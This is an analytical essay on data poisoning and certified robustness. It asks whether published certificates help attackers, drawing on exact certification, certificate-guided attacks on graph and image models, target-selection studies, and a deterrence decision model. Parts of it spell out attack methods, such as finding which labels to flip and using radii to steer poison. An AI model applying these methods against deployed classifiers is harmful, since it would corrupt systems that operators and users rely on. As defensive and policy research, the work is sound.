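The certificates also influenced the choice of targets. Koh and colleagues ran the KKT attack and the improved min-max attack on the two text datasets, which they considered more vulnerable, partly because MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish had certificates. When they tried the influence attack on those two with 3% poison, it barely changed the error on MNIST-1-7 and raised it from 1% to 8% on Dogfish. The published bounds had correctly pointed these attackers away from harder targets.

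### Flipped labels in a graph

The 2017 bound is approximate even when the algorithm works perfectly. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) set out to compute the exact worst case for graph neural networks trained on only a few labelled items, when an attacker flips some of those labels.

For an ordinary neural network, the only way to learn what training will produce is to run it. Sabanayagam and colleagues avoid this by using a known result about very wide networks. As the width grows without limit, a network trained with a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine that measures similarity between items with the neural tangent kernel, which can be calculated from the network's design. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so its solutions are the ones that satisfy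 a short list of equations and inequalities. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, after which Koh and colleagues named their attack. Replacing the training procedure with these conditions turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary single-level one.

For two classes, written as $+1$ and $-1$, the model's score for item $t$ is

$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde{y}_i\, \alpha_i\, Q_{ti},$$

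where $m$ is the number of labelled items, $\tilde{y}_i$ the label of item $i$ after the attack, $\alpha_i$ the weight that training gives to that item, and $Q_{ti}$ its similarity to item $t$. The sign of the score decides the class, so the attacker wants to push the score across zero.

Products of unknowns such as $\tilde{y}_i\alpha_i$ are hard for solvers to handle. But each label is either 1 or -1, so the product is either $\alpha_i$ or $-\alpha_i$, and a few linear inequalities can express that choice exactly. After several similar replacements, the whole problem is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. If even the best attack leaves the score on its original side of zero, the prediction is certified. If the score crosses zero, the label variables in the solution show which labels to flip.

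The paper opens with an example on the Karate Club network, a small, much-studied map of friendships among club members. The method found a single label flip that cuts the accuracy of a standard graph neural network by 50%. The opening figure marks the member whose label the attacker should flip. A simpler neural network without the usual non-linear step withstood the worst single flip considerably better.

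Sabanayagam and colleagues ran per-input and collective certificates on Cora-MLb, the two largest classes of a network of machine learning papers. Only 20 papers had labels, so a budget of 20% means four flipped labels. At that budget, the per-input certificates covered no predictions for any of the neural networks tested. The collective certificate guaranteed that over 40% of predictions on a random sample of 50 papers would stay the same for every neural network.

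These certificates are exact for infinitely wide networks, so the zero means that every unlabelled paper has a set of four or fewer flips that changes its class. The solver can find such a set for one paper at a time, so an attacker who targets a single paper can always succeed. Damage to the whole classification is limited, because the collective result shows that no single set of four flips changes as much as 60% of the sampled predictions.

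The ceiling on the attacker's damage also hardly rises over some ranges of budget. For the standard graph network, the collective certificate was the same at a budget of 25% (five flipped labels) as at 20% (four), so an attacker could learn from the curve that a fifth flip would gain him nothing. Sabanayagam and colleagues saw similar plateaus with other networks and datasets and don't know the cause.

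With only 20 labels, an attacker would not need the method to find which ones to flip. Sabanayagam and colleagues call trying every combination infeasible beyond one or two flips, which seems too pessimistic for 20 labels. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of them, and a support vector machine with 20 training examples takes almost no time to train. The method becomes useful with more labels, but it also slows down. The per-input version needs three yes-or-no variables for every labelled item, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The researchers put the practical limit at graphs the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer, both standard citation networks. For more than two classes, they also tested a faster, incomplete version, and its results often matched the exact ones.

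### A whole training run as one program

Real networks have a finite width, so the certificates of Sabanayagam and colleagues hold for them only with high probability and if the network is wide enough. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) instead write the training run itself as an optimisation problem, without an idealised network. For each training example, a yes-or-no variable records whether the attacker has changed it, and the sum of these variables may not exceed the attacker's budget. Further constraints reproduce every calculation in training: the model's output on each example, the loss, the gradient, and the parameter update. The last constraints apply the trained model to the test set and count its errors. All the constraints are exact, so an optimal solution is the worst attack on that training run.

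Only the quantity to maximise depends on the attacker's aim. Sosnin and colleagues maximised test errors in one experiment and total training loss in another, and they describe how to adapt the program to targeted and backdoor attacks.

They state that every feasible solution is a valid poisoning attack, every bound from the solver is a sound certificate, and solving the program to the end gives both the optimal attack and the exact certificate. Known attacks can serve as starting points for the solver, and "primal solutions found by the solver directly constitute strong poisoning attacks".

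All the experiments used linear models. The speed tests used Iris, with 80 training flowers in two classes. The attack on 50 labels used Diabetes, and the label-flip tests used Halfmoons, the synthetic set of 100 points. The solver could find the exact worst case within an hour for up to five flips. With more flips, it stopped with a gap between the damage from the attack it had found and the bound it had certified.

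In the Iris experiment, Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker replace eight of the 80 flowers with any data, then tried several ways to speed up the solver. Tighter limits on the variables lowered the certified bound faster but had almost no effect on the attack. A separate local search improved the attack by swapping a few poisoned examples for clean ones, retraining the model in large batches on a graphics processor, and keeping any change that did more damage. It found strong attacks quickly, which let the solver discard more possibilities and finish the proof much sooner.

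An attacker needs only the local search. Most of the difficulty of exact certification lies in proving that no better attack exists, and the attacker gains nothing from that proof. For up to about four flipped labels, the local search can even try every combination, which proves its result optimal. With 100 points, four flips already give 3.9 million combinations, and five would give 75 million.

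### Publishing the value, the method or the solution

An exact computation produces an optimal value, such as "five flips can reduce accuracy to 70%", and a solution, which is the list of examples to change. Researchers can publish the value, the solution, or the method for computing them without publishing the others, and the three differ greatly in how close they bring an attacker to a working attack.

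The value doesn't identify which examples to change. An attacker can learn from it how much an attack could achieve, and therefore when to stop looking for a better one. It can come close to revealing the attack only when the number of changes is tiny. If an operator announces that flipping one label out of 20 halves a model's accuracy, someone who can retrain the model needs at most 20 attempts to find that label. He could have made those attempts without the announcement, but now he knows one will work. By contrast, an exact radius of 30 for the bank notice leaves roughly $10^{90}$ ways to choose 31 messages out of 10,000.

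The method gives an attack only to people who can supply its inputs. It applies to models its inventors have never seen, so its release has the widest reach and can't be undone. Sabanayagam and colleagues released their code and, like Gosch and colleagues, judge that the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse. How much the release helps attackers also depends on what they already had. Earlier work by Lingam and others, which Sabanayagam and colleagues cite, used the same kernel to build an attack on graph networks without certifying anything. On a smaller version of Cora-ML, one flip from that attack cut accuracy by over 17%.

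Only the solution is an attack in itself, and it works against one model. The marked member of the Karate Club and the marked patients in the Diabetes figure are solutions, but they are harmless because both come from benchmarks. For a filter in daily use, the risk would depend largely on what an attacker has to do to use the solution. A solution of the 2017 kind is a set of new texts, which anyone with a few accounts could submit, while a list of labels to flip is useful only to someone with access to the stored labels.

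The operator computes the solution from training data he has already collected, and changing those data does not affect a model that is already trained. The list becomes dangerous at the next training run, if the operator uses the same data again. Spam filters are retrained often, so for them this could be soon.

### What the attacker has to know

All three methods assume a white-box attacker. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's algorithm. They argue that relying on secrecy is poor security practice and that determined attackers can often reverse-engineer the details. Koh and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the test set. The exact certificates for graph networks require the whole graph and every label, and those of Sosnin and colleagues require every detail of the training run.

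The operator has all of this, so he needs only time and hardware to run the computation. For an outsider, the main obstacle is getting the training data. A spammer, for example, sees his own messages but not the 10,000 that the filter learns from.

Koh and colleagues tested how well attacks work when the attacker is wrong about how the defender trains. They computed attacks on Enron for one set of training choices, then had the defender use up to ten times more or less regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small), a different loss, or a single pass over the data. The attacks mostly kept working. When the defender filtered only by distance and used the weakest regularisation, the min-max attack still caused 22% errors, while the influence attack fell below 10%. But when the defender used a different loss or a single pass, the filter that deletes badly fitted examples greatly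 reduced the damage from all three attacks, because the poison had been fitted to a different model from the one the defender trained.

Based on these tests, keeping training settings secret looks like weak protection. But the attacker had the defender's real training emails in all of them, so they don't show how well an attack would work if the attacker computed it from similar data instead.

The attack that Sosnin and colleagues compute requires the most demanding computation and may also be the most fragile. They compute it for a single training run, so the same poison may do less harm if the operator shuffles the data before retraining. The attacks on support vector machines don't have this problem, because full training reaches the same boundary whatever the order of the data.

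Exact methods have so far worked only on very small problems. The approximate algorithm of 2017 handled 25,000 reviews, and a later algorithm based on it caused more errors on the same data. An attacker who wants to poison a large model will turn to approximate methods like these, or to neither kind. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite Carlini and others, who showed that $60 would have been enough to poison several widely used datasets collected from the web.

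## Experiments in which attackers used certificates

A certified radius does not include a method of attack, so only experiments can show whether knowing it makes an attack easier. In several studies, researchers built attacks that use certified radii during the search and compared them with ordinary attacks. A 2023 study concerns poisoning, and a 2024 study concerns test-time attacks and is the basis for Cullen and colleagues' call for secrecy.

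### Poisoning a graph at its weakest nodes

In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) poisoned graph neural networks by adding and removing links before training. Their attacker wants the network to misclassify as many nodes as possible but may change only a fixed number of links, so changes aimed at nodes that will keep their class anyway are wasted. A node's certified radius is here the number of link changes that provably cannot alter its classification. The researchers reasoned that the attacker could use these radii to identify which nodes to leave alone.

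They computed the radii with randomised smoothing, which Rosenfeld and colleagues had applied to flipped labels. The attacker makes 20 copies of the graph, flips each possible link in each copy with a small probability, and trains a model on every copy. The more of the 20 models that give a node its correct label, the larger its radius $K$. The attack then tries to maximise a weighted sum of the nodes' losses, in which each node has the weight

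$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{K}}.$$

A node with a radius of 0 has a weight of 0.5, and a node with a radius of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, so most of the changed links end up near nodes with small radii. The weights can be added to any attack that maximises a loss. Wang and colleagues added them to two poisoning attacks: Minmax, which alternates between training the model and changing links to raise its loss, and MetaTrain, which chooses the links by meta-learning.

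The researchers tested the attacks on two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, and on BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers. The attacker could change links up to a limit of 20% of the graph's total, which is nearly 1,100 on Cora. Each result is an average over five random splits of the nodes into 10% for training, 10% for tuning and 80% for testing. On Cora, the researchers report relative gains of 12.2% over Minmax and 10.3% over MetaTrain.

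For comparison, they also tried random weights and two weights that anyone who can see the graph could compute. One favours nodes with few links (low degree), and the other favours nodes far from the centre of the network (low centrality).

| Network | Attack | No weights | Random | Degree | Centrality | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Minmax | 62% | 65% | 61% | 60% | 55% |
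| Cora | MetaTrain | 68% | 72% | 66% | 66% | 62% |
| Citeseer | Minmax | 63% | 68% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Citeseer | MetaTrain | 61% | 64% | 59% | 58% | 52% |
| BlogCatalog | Minmax | 35% | 40% | 32% | 32% | 29% |
| BlogCatalog | MetaTrain | 31% | 35% | 28% | 27% | 24% |

The paper describes these figures as the share of test nodes misclassified after the attack, but they must be the share still classified correctly. If they were error rates, the certificate weights would be the worst choice in every row and random weights the best, the opposite of what the researchers conclude. The reported gains are also close to the relative drops in accuracy, which are 11% for a fall from 62% to 55% and 9% for a fall from 68% to 62%.

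Without an attack, the network classifies 84% of Cora's test nodes correctly. Minmax lowers that accuracy by 22 percentage points without the weights and by 29 with them. MetaTrain lowers it by 16 points without the weights and by 22 with them. The weights therefore made the drop in accuracy about a third larger for both attacks.

Weighting nodes by centrality alone, without certificates, achieved roughly 30% to 60% of this improvement, depending on the network and the attack. The researchers did not test weights based on an ordinary model's confidence in each node, which would have been the most informative comparison. A confident model tends to resist small changes, and confidence takes far less computation than a certificate. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the remaining gain depends on certificates in particular.

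### The attacker's own certificates

The victim in these experiments was a standard graph network without a certificate, so its operator had no bounds to publish. The radii were for a different model, the majority vote of networks that the attacker trained on noisy copies of the graph.

The attacker's radii also covered different nodes from those an operator would probably report on. The attacker did not know the labels of the test nodes, so he computed radii for the training nodes, hoping that a model that failed on those would fail elsewhere too. An operator who attached a radius to each prediction would publish radii for the test nodes. The attacker also recomputed his radii on the altered graph at every second step of ten, training 100 models in total, whereas a published list would describe only the clean graph.

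The study therefore supports the claim that radii contain information an attacker can use, but it does not test whether publishing the radii would supply that information. Anyone who can run this attack can already compute the radii, because they have the graph, the training labels and enough computing power. But the attacker does not need to know the victim's exact design. At a smaller budget, the two poisoning attacks reduced accuracy on Cora to 66% and 67% for a simpler type of network, compared with 63% and 65% for the network they were designed for.

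The paper's settings also cast doubt on whether the radii were valid certificates. The researchers flip each possible link with a probability of 0.001, train 20 models and ask for 90% confidence. Even if all 20 models agree, this establishes only that a model trained on a noisy copy is right at least 89% of the time, because $0.1^{1/20} \approx 0.89$. That is too little to certify even one link. A certificate calculated only from the vote has to allow for a learning method that gives the right answer whenever one particular link is intact and the wrong answer whenever it is flipped. Such a method is right 99.9% of the time under the noise, but wrong 99.9% of the time if an attacker flips that link.

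With these settings, every radius should be zero and every weight the same, so the weights should have made no difference. But the weights did make a difference, and the paper plots nodes with a range of radii, so either the paper misstates a setting or the attack used something other than valid certificates. The numbers may still have reflected how consistently the retrained models classified each node correctly, which would be useful to an attacker even if the numbers weren't valid certificates.

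Weighting predictions by their radii also works at test time. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, attacked models that label every pixel of an image, and gave pixels with small radii more weight. The weighted attack reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels by up to 50% more, in relative terms, than the same attack without weights. The attacker again has to divide one budget among many predictions. A spammer who cares about a single bank notice has only one prediction to attack, so using the radii this way would not help him.

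### The Certification Aware Attack

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues used radii to control the search for an altered image. Most of the models they attacked also use randomised smoothing, but the noise goes into the input. The model classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise of strength $\sigma$, and the most common class wins. The certified radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(E_0) - \Phi^{-1}(E_1)\Big),$$

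where $E_0$ is a lower limit on the winner's share of the copies, $E_1$ an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. These shares are called class expectations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 5%, the radius is 0.73, meaning that no change to the image with a Euclidean length below 0.73 alters the result.

In the first of the attack's two stages, the image still gets its correct class, and the attack moves it in the direction that most quickly narrows that class's lead over the others. Each step is slightly longer than the certified radius, since no shorter step can change the class. If the first step fails, the attack computes a new radius for the altered image and steps again, each time to a point outside all the regions already proved safe.

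The second stage starts once the image's predicted class has changed. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that a wrong answer can have a certificate too. Every image within the certified radius gets the same wrong answer, so the attack can move the image back towards the original by a little less than the radius and it will still be misclassified. The attack repeats this to make the change as small as possible, so that people and automated checks are less likely to notice it.

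The main comparison was with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes steps of a fixed length and uses no certificates. The results for $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were:

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median change | Median excess over the certified radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Certification Aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 s |
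| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet | Certification Aware | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 s |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 s |

On CIFAR-10 the new attack and PGD succeeded about equally often, but the new one needed changes about 10% smaller and took a quarter as long. On ImageNet the median change fell by almost half, but each median covers only an attack's successes, and the new attack may have failed on the images that need the largest changes. Comparing how far each change exceeds the image's own radius partly corrects for this, and still favours the new attack. With more noise ($\sigma = 1.0$), the new attack's success rate on ImageNet fell to 52%, while PGD reached 91%. To limit computation, the researchers chose PGD's ImageNet settings using only 50 images, so better settings might narrow the new attack's lead.

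None of these attacks broke a certificate, as Cullen and colleagues stress. The certificates helped the attacker find a smaller change outside the guaranteed region, and find it faster.

It is less clear how much of this gain came from the certificates. PGD, as the researchers describe it, has no stage for shrinking a change that already works. An attacker could add one without certificates, for example by repeatedly moving the image halfway back toward the original and checking its class. The researchers compared their method with other attacks but not with the same two-stage search run without radii.

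Their test on a CIFAR-10 model trained by a different method, MACER, gives more reason to suspect that some of the attack's advantage may come from parts of its design other than the certificates. The certificates for this model were so loose that, at the lowest noise level, the median successful change was about 24 times the radius. Steps just beyond such a small radius would make slow progress, yet the attack still found smaller changes than PGD (0.83 against 1.03). In a smaller test on MNIST, the attack also did well against a model certified with interval bounds, though the researchers had not fully explored the settings of either attack.

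### The case for secrecy

Cullen and colleagues concluded from these results that the only appropriate defence is to treat certificates and class expectations as "highly confidential information that must not be released". They still released their attack code, arguing that disclosing attacks improves security.

Anyone who knows the class expectations and the noise level can calculate the radius, so withholding the radius alone would not be enough. Even when attackers overestimated a noise level of 1.0 by half, their attacks still made smaller changes than PGD under some conditions. Cullen and colleagues propose that operators release only the predicted label, without any score. They expect this to make attacks much harder, since an attacker would first have to build a substitute model, but they left testing this to future work.

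A label-only service would still leak some information. Qu and colleagues point out that computing a pixel's radius requires only the pixel's predictions. An outsider can submit many noisy copies of an image and count the labels, which gives a radius for a slightly noisier version of the model. An operator could make this harder by limiting queries. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) examines attacks that use labels alone to infer whether an example was in the training data. To study these attacks, the paper compares the average certified radii of examples inside and outside the training set.

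The attacker again computed the certificates himself, so these experiments also don't show that an operator's publication helped. He could compute gradients through the model and knew the noise level, and the reported times include certifying each image. An attacker with that much access learns little from a published radius. Publication would matter more to someone who can only submit images and read the replies. If each reply includes a radius, he gets one for every altered image he tries, but he has no gradients to help him find the right direction in which to change the image.

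In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argued more broadly that using certificates at all may weaken security, because an attacker who can see them knows more than he would about an uncertified model. All the attacks in their 2024 experiments, including PGD, targeted certified models, so the experiments did not test whether an uncertified model would have been safer.

The warning nevertheless appears in work on standards. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, lists exploitable robustness certificates as a source of risk and describes an adversary who efficiently builds attacks just outside the certified region. It also says that certification methods currently cover only changes to pixels, which omits the poisoning certificates that researchers had been publishing since at least 2017.

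### What carries over to poisoning

The Certification Aware Attack depends on fast trials. The model is already trained, so the attack can alter an image, check the result and compute a new radius in a fraction of a second. A poisoning attacker has to train a model to see what a change does, and usually many models to compute a certificate. The method in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), for example, requires training many CIFAR-10 models. Few attackers would have the computing power for a long search that computes a new certificate at every step, except on models as small as those that Wang, Pang and Dong attacked.

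A published poisoning radius is more valuable to an outsider than a published test-time radius because it is harder to compute. With enough queries, an attacker may be able to reconstruct a secret test-time radius. To reconstruct the spam filter's poisoning radius, he would need the 10,000 training messages and 220 trained models. Publishing it would give him a number he probably couldn't have computed, though whether that helps him depends on what he can do with it.

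A poisoner could use a certified radius as the first stage of the image attack did, to skip changes that are too small. A radius of 30 for the bank notice means that he need not try 30 or fewer changes. If he would otherwise have tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32, the radius saves him five trials. But the radius only set the length of the step in the image attack, which got its direction from gradients, and a count of messages gives a poisoner no direction. The saving is also small if the certificate is loose. If the filter actually withstands 100 insertions, an attacker who starts at 31 is still far short of the number he needs.

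A closer counterpart to moving back is withdrawing some of the poison. Suppose the attacker inserts enough poison to switch 36 of the filter's 220 small models. The vote on the bank notice was 140 to 80 for "legitimate" and is now 116 to 104 for "spam". If ties go to "legitimate", the wrong verdict has a certified radius of 5, so the attacker can withdraw any five of his messages and know, without retraining any models, that the notice will still be classified as spam. He needs the radius of the poisoned filter for this, so he can't rely on the one the operator published before the attack. He would have to compute the new radius with the operator's data or wait for the operator to publish it.

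A poisoner often never sees the model he is trying to corrupt. An image attacker works on the model that will classify his image, but a poisoner submits messages before the operator trains the filter. Before training, the operator may also add thousands of new messages, delete some of the poison or change the training settings, so a radius published for the current filter is only a rough estimate for the next one.

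The exception is a model that its operator updates repeatedly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies poisoners who adapt as a model learns from new feedback, which is common when developers fine-tune models on users' ratings. Such an attacker could use each update to test an attack, while the operator pays for the training.

If the operator published a new radius for the bank notice after every update, and the rest of the training data hardly changed, the attacker would get something close to the feedback that guides an image attack. For example, he might insert ten messages and see the radius fall from 30 to 24. Each switched vote lowers the radius by one, so six more models have switched their votes on the notice, and the batch worked fairly well. If the next ten messages lower the radius by only one, he can go back to the first kind. With labels alone, he would see no difference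 until the verdict changed. Nobody seems to have tested such an attack, but it is possible given how the voting certificate is calculated, and it is the clearest way the warning about test-time certificates could apply to poisoning.

Releasing only labels would probably work better against poisoning than against test-time attacks, because an outsider can submit noisy copies of an image and count the results but can't ask an operator to retrain a filter on noisy copies of its training data. When certificates are based on parameter ranges, an outsider can't calculate the radius even from an ordinary confidence score, the way he could from vote counts, though the score may still hint at which predictions are fragile.

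### Later poisoning studies

No published experiment appears to have given a poisoning attacker a defender's own certificates and measured how much they helped. Several studies include both attacks and poisoning certificates, but for other reasons. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran attacks with 10% and 20% of the data poisoned and found that its certified lower bound on performance was conservative. The 2024 work on diffusion denoising tested its defence against the attacks in an existing benchmark, with their usual settings. These tests measure how well a defence or its bound holds up against attackers who don't use the certificate.

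In other experiments, attackers target the certificate itself. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack that chooses poison to reduce a model's certified radius, weakening its guarantees against test-time attacks. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) considers systems that certify each answer as they run and withhold those they can't certify. An attacker who plants a backdoor can make such a system withhold answers constantly and rely on its fallback. Neither attack requires the operator to publish anything.

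The closest later study, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is about choosing targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used an existing attack, gradient matching, to try to make a model misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes as each of the nine wrong classes. The attacker could make barely visible changes to 500 training images, or 1% of the total. They ran each of the 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but success varied widely between attacks. About 59% of the attacks worked every time, and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

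Xu and colleagues then looked for ways to predict these differences without running an attack. Their simplest measure is the share of correct predictions for an image across all 40 passes over the data in each of 100 clean training runs. Images that the model often gets wrong during training are easier to poison. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on average for images with low scores. For those with high scores, the rate was as low as 47% for some wrong classes. The weights in the graph attack may have captured this kind of consistency, which can be measured without a certificate.

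Two finer measures also take account of which wrong class the attacker wants. The first is how far the model's parameters must be moved, in a single adjustment in the direction that favours that class, to change the prediction. An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute this but none of the training data, so anyone who can download a model can use it to rank possible targets.

The second measure is a lower bound on the share of poison needed to reach one particular set of altered parameters that would produce the wrong answer. It guarantees less than a certificate because a different set might take less poison to reach. If the measure were published, an attacker could use it to rank predictions, but it would not prove that any prediction is safe.

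These results roughly indicate how much a list of radii could help an attacker who is free to choose his target. An attacker who picked a plane and a wrong class at random would succeed about 79% of the time, and one who chose from the low-scoring images about 94%, although the two figures come from different sets of images. Both figures assume a white-box attacker. Xu and colleagues note that attacks built on a substitute model do much worse, so limited access to the real model and its data may lower an attacker's success rate more than a ranking would raise it. They present their measures mainly as a way for defenders to find the predictions that need protection.

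## How a published bound changes an attacker's decision

The attackers in these experiments had already decided to attack. A real spammer first has to decide whether poisoning a filter is worth the trouble, how much poison to prepare and which filter to target. A published bound can affect all three decisions, even if it doesn't help him build the attack.

### What survives publication

Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. A poisoning certificate doesn't need a secret key. Sosnin and colleagues' exact certificates hold even against an attacker who sees the model's parameters at every step of training and adjusts the attack in response.

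The principle helps the operator only within the certified budget. Beyond it, the operator has to hope that an attacker doesn't find the right changes, lacks the resources to make them or never tries. Publishing the bound can make each of these more or less likely.

An attacker can also choose an attack that the threat model excludes. Sosnin and colleagues assume the attacker can influence only the training data, so their certificates don't cover someone who tampers with the training code. To state a bound properly, an operator must say what it covers, and an attacker can use that to work out what it doesn't cover.

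How much the bound itself helps an attacker depends on what he already knows. If he knows everything about the filter, publication only saves him the time needed to compute the radius. He can also test real attacks on his own copy of the filter, which is more useful to him than any bound.

A spammer who knows the method but has never seen the training mail has more to gain from publication, because it gives him the radius of the real filter. Without it, he could collect his own messages and train a similar set of models on them, but he would get only the radius of those models.

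An attacker who knows nothing else about the filter can do little with a published radius of 30, because he doesn't know what counts as a change, how many messages the filter learns from, or how loose the proof is. He does learn that the operator considers poisoning possible, which he may not have known.

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) distinguishes general from target-specific information for governments deciding what to keep from terrorists. General information serves research or good government, but an attacker can analyse it to find unknown weak points. In 2003, for example, the doctoral student Sean Gorman used public sources to map the US fibre-optic network and found its choke points. Target-specific information reveals known weaknesses of a particular site. Certification methods and benchmark results are general information, while the radius of a filter in daily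 use is target-specific.

### A small decision model

This model uses invented numbers to show how a bound can deter an attacker. Let $T$ be the smallest number of poisoned examples that makes the filter block the bank notice. The attacker doesn't know $T$ and considers every whole number from 1 to 100 equally likely. Success is worth 200 to him, each poisoned example costs him 1, and he can place at most 70.

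If he places $n$ examples, he succeeds whenever $T \le n$, which has a probability of $n/100$. His expected gain is

$$200 \cdot \frac{n}{100} - n = n.$$

Each additional example is worth twice its cost, so the attacker places all 70. He then has a 70% chance of success and an expected gain of 70.

Suppose the operator publishes a certified radius of 60. That leaves 40 possible values of $T$, from 61 to 100, and 70 examples are enough for only ten of them. The chance of success falls to 25% and the expected gain to $0.25 \times 200 - 70 = -20$. No smaller attack has a positive expected gain either, so the attacker stays away. If the operator instead publishes the exact threshold of 65, the attacker places 65 examples, succeeds for certain and gains 135.

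A second attacker, to whom success is worth only 80, behaves differently:

| What the attacker knows | Examples placed | Chance of success | Expected gain if success is worth 200 | Expected gain if success is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 70% | 70 | −14 |
| $T$ is above 30 | 70 | 57% | 44 | −24 |
| $T$ is above 60 | 70 | 25% | −20 | −50 |
| $T$ is 65 | 65 | 100% | 135 | 15 |

Publishing a radius of 30 doesn't change what the first attacker does. He expects to gain less, but he still places 70 examples, so the filter is as safe as it would have been without publication. In this model, he decides not to attack only once the radius reaches 54.

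The first attacker beats every filter whose threshold is 70 or less, whether or not he knows the exact thresholds. Knowing them raises his average gain from 70 to about 115, because he doesn't waste poison or attack filters he can't beat. The second attacker should worry operators more. He leaves filters alone when he doesn't know their thresholds, because he wouldn't gain on average by attacking them. If he knew the exact thresholds, he would attack every filter with a threshold of 70 or less and succeed each time.

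### Why a lower bound makes every plan less promising

The fall in the chance of success doesn't depend on the threshold being equally likely to take any value. Let $F(n)$ be the probability, in the attacker's view, that $T \le n$. Suppose he learns that $T$ is above $r$ and nothing else. A plan with $r$ examples or fewer now has no chance. A plan with more than $r$ examples succeeds with probability

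$$\frac{F(n) - F(r)}{1 - F(r)}.$$

Subtracting this from the original chance gives

$$F(n) - \frac{F(n) - F(r)}{1 - F(r)} = \frac{F(r)\,\big(1 - F(n)\big)}{1 - F(r)} \ge 0.$$

No factor on the right can be negative, so the new chance can't exceed the old one. For 70 examples and a radius of 60, the difference is $0.6 \times 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.45$, which is the drop from 70% to 25%. Each plan still costs the same, so the attacker's best expected gain can't rise either.

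Despite this result, publishing a bound can still hurt the operator of a filter, because the attacker can change his plan in response. Suppose he believes that 90% of filters have a threshold of 10 and the rest a threshold of 60. If no bound is published, he places 10 examples, for an expected gain of $0.9 \times 200 - 10 = 170$. Placing 60 would guarantee success but gain only 140. His 10 examples fail against a filter with a threshold of 60. But if the operator of that filter publishes a radius of 30, the attacker infers that its threshold is 60, places 60 examples and succeeds. His expected gain has fallen from 170 to 140, as the proof requires, but the operator has suffered a successful attack that would otherwise have failed.

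The proof also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the radius except that $T$ is larger. In practice, the size of the radius is evidence about $T$. When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own defence, the number of labels they had to flip roughly followed the certified number. An attacker who believes that thresholds are usually about twice the radius will take a radius of 12 to mean a threshold near 24, and will be far more confident about $T$ than before.

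An attacker may even mistake the bound for the number of poisoned examples needed to succeed. The second attacker in the table would not attack an unknown filter, but if he thinks a radius of 12 means that 13 examples are enough, he expects to gain 67. When the bound is loose, his attack fails, but the operator could have avoided it by not publishing the bound, and the attacker may try again with more poison.

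### Choosing among targets

Few spammers care which filter they get past, so suppose the first attacker can choose between two filters that are worth the same to him, with published radii of 60 and 10. Without the radii he would pick at random, but knowing them he always picks the weaker filter, where 70 examples give him a 67% chance of success. If his beliefs about thresholds are right, publication raises his overall success rate from about 46% to 67%. The operator of the stronger filter is better off because attacks shift to the weaker one, whose operator is worse off.

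The same can happen within a single filter if the operator publishes a radius for every message. The experiments on target choice roughly indicate how much an attacker can gain by picking the easiest targets.

Counterterrorism researchers have analysed this kind of redirection for two decades. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a model by Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. A defender divides her resources among several targets, and an attacker observes the allocation and attacks one. An attack on target $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and success is worth $a_i$ to the attacker, so he picks the target with the highest $a_i p_i$. The defender doesn't know the values $a_i$.

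For example, suppose that blocking the bank notice is worth 100 to a spammer and blocking a newsletter is worth 40. If his chances of success are 30% and 60%, his expected gain is 30 from the notice and 24 from the newsletter, so he targets the notice. If the operator cuts his chance with the notice to 20%, he switches to the newsletter. This helps the operator if the newsletter matters less to her than the notice, but if it matters more, the extra protection can leave her worse off. Bier concludes that a target can be "too secure" for the defender's good.

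In this model a single defender never loses by making her defences public. She can always announce the allocation she would have chosen in secret, and she may find another that steers the attacker towards a less valuable target. Public defences can also deter him if attacking has an opportunity cost $K$, the value of what he gives up by attacking. He then attacks only if some $a_i p_i$ is greater than $K$.

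When each target has a separate defender, the defenders are collectively worse off. Each gains by pushing the attacker towards the others, so they end up in what Bier calls a "security race" and spend more than a single defender would. Competing mail providers could similarly race to publish large radii. Since a larger radius often reduces accuracy, their users could end up with worse filters and about as many attacks.

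Several of Bier's assumptions don't fit poisoning well. She assumes that the defender chooses defences knowing the attacker will see them. A spam filter's operator would more likely choose the number of models for accuracy and compute the radii afterwards, so the radii wouldn't be designed to steer attackers. Bier herself says that a defender who has protected the wrong targets might prefer secrecy.

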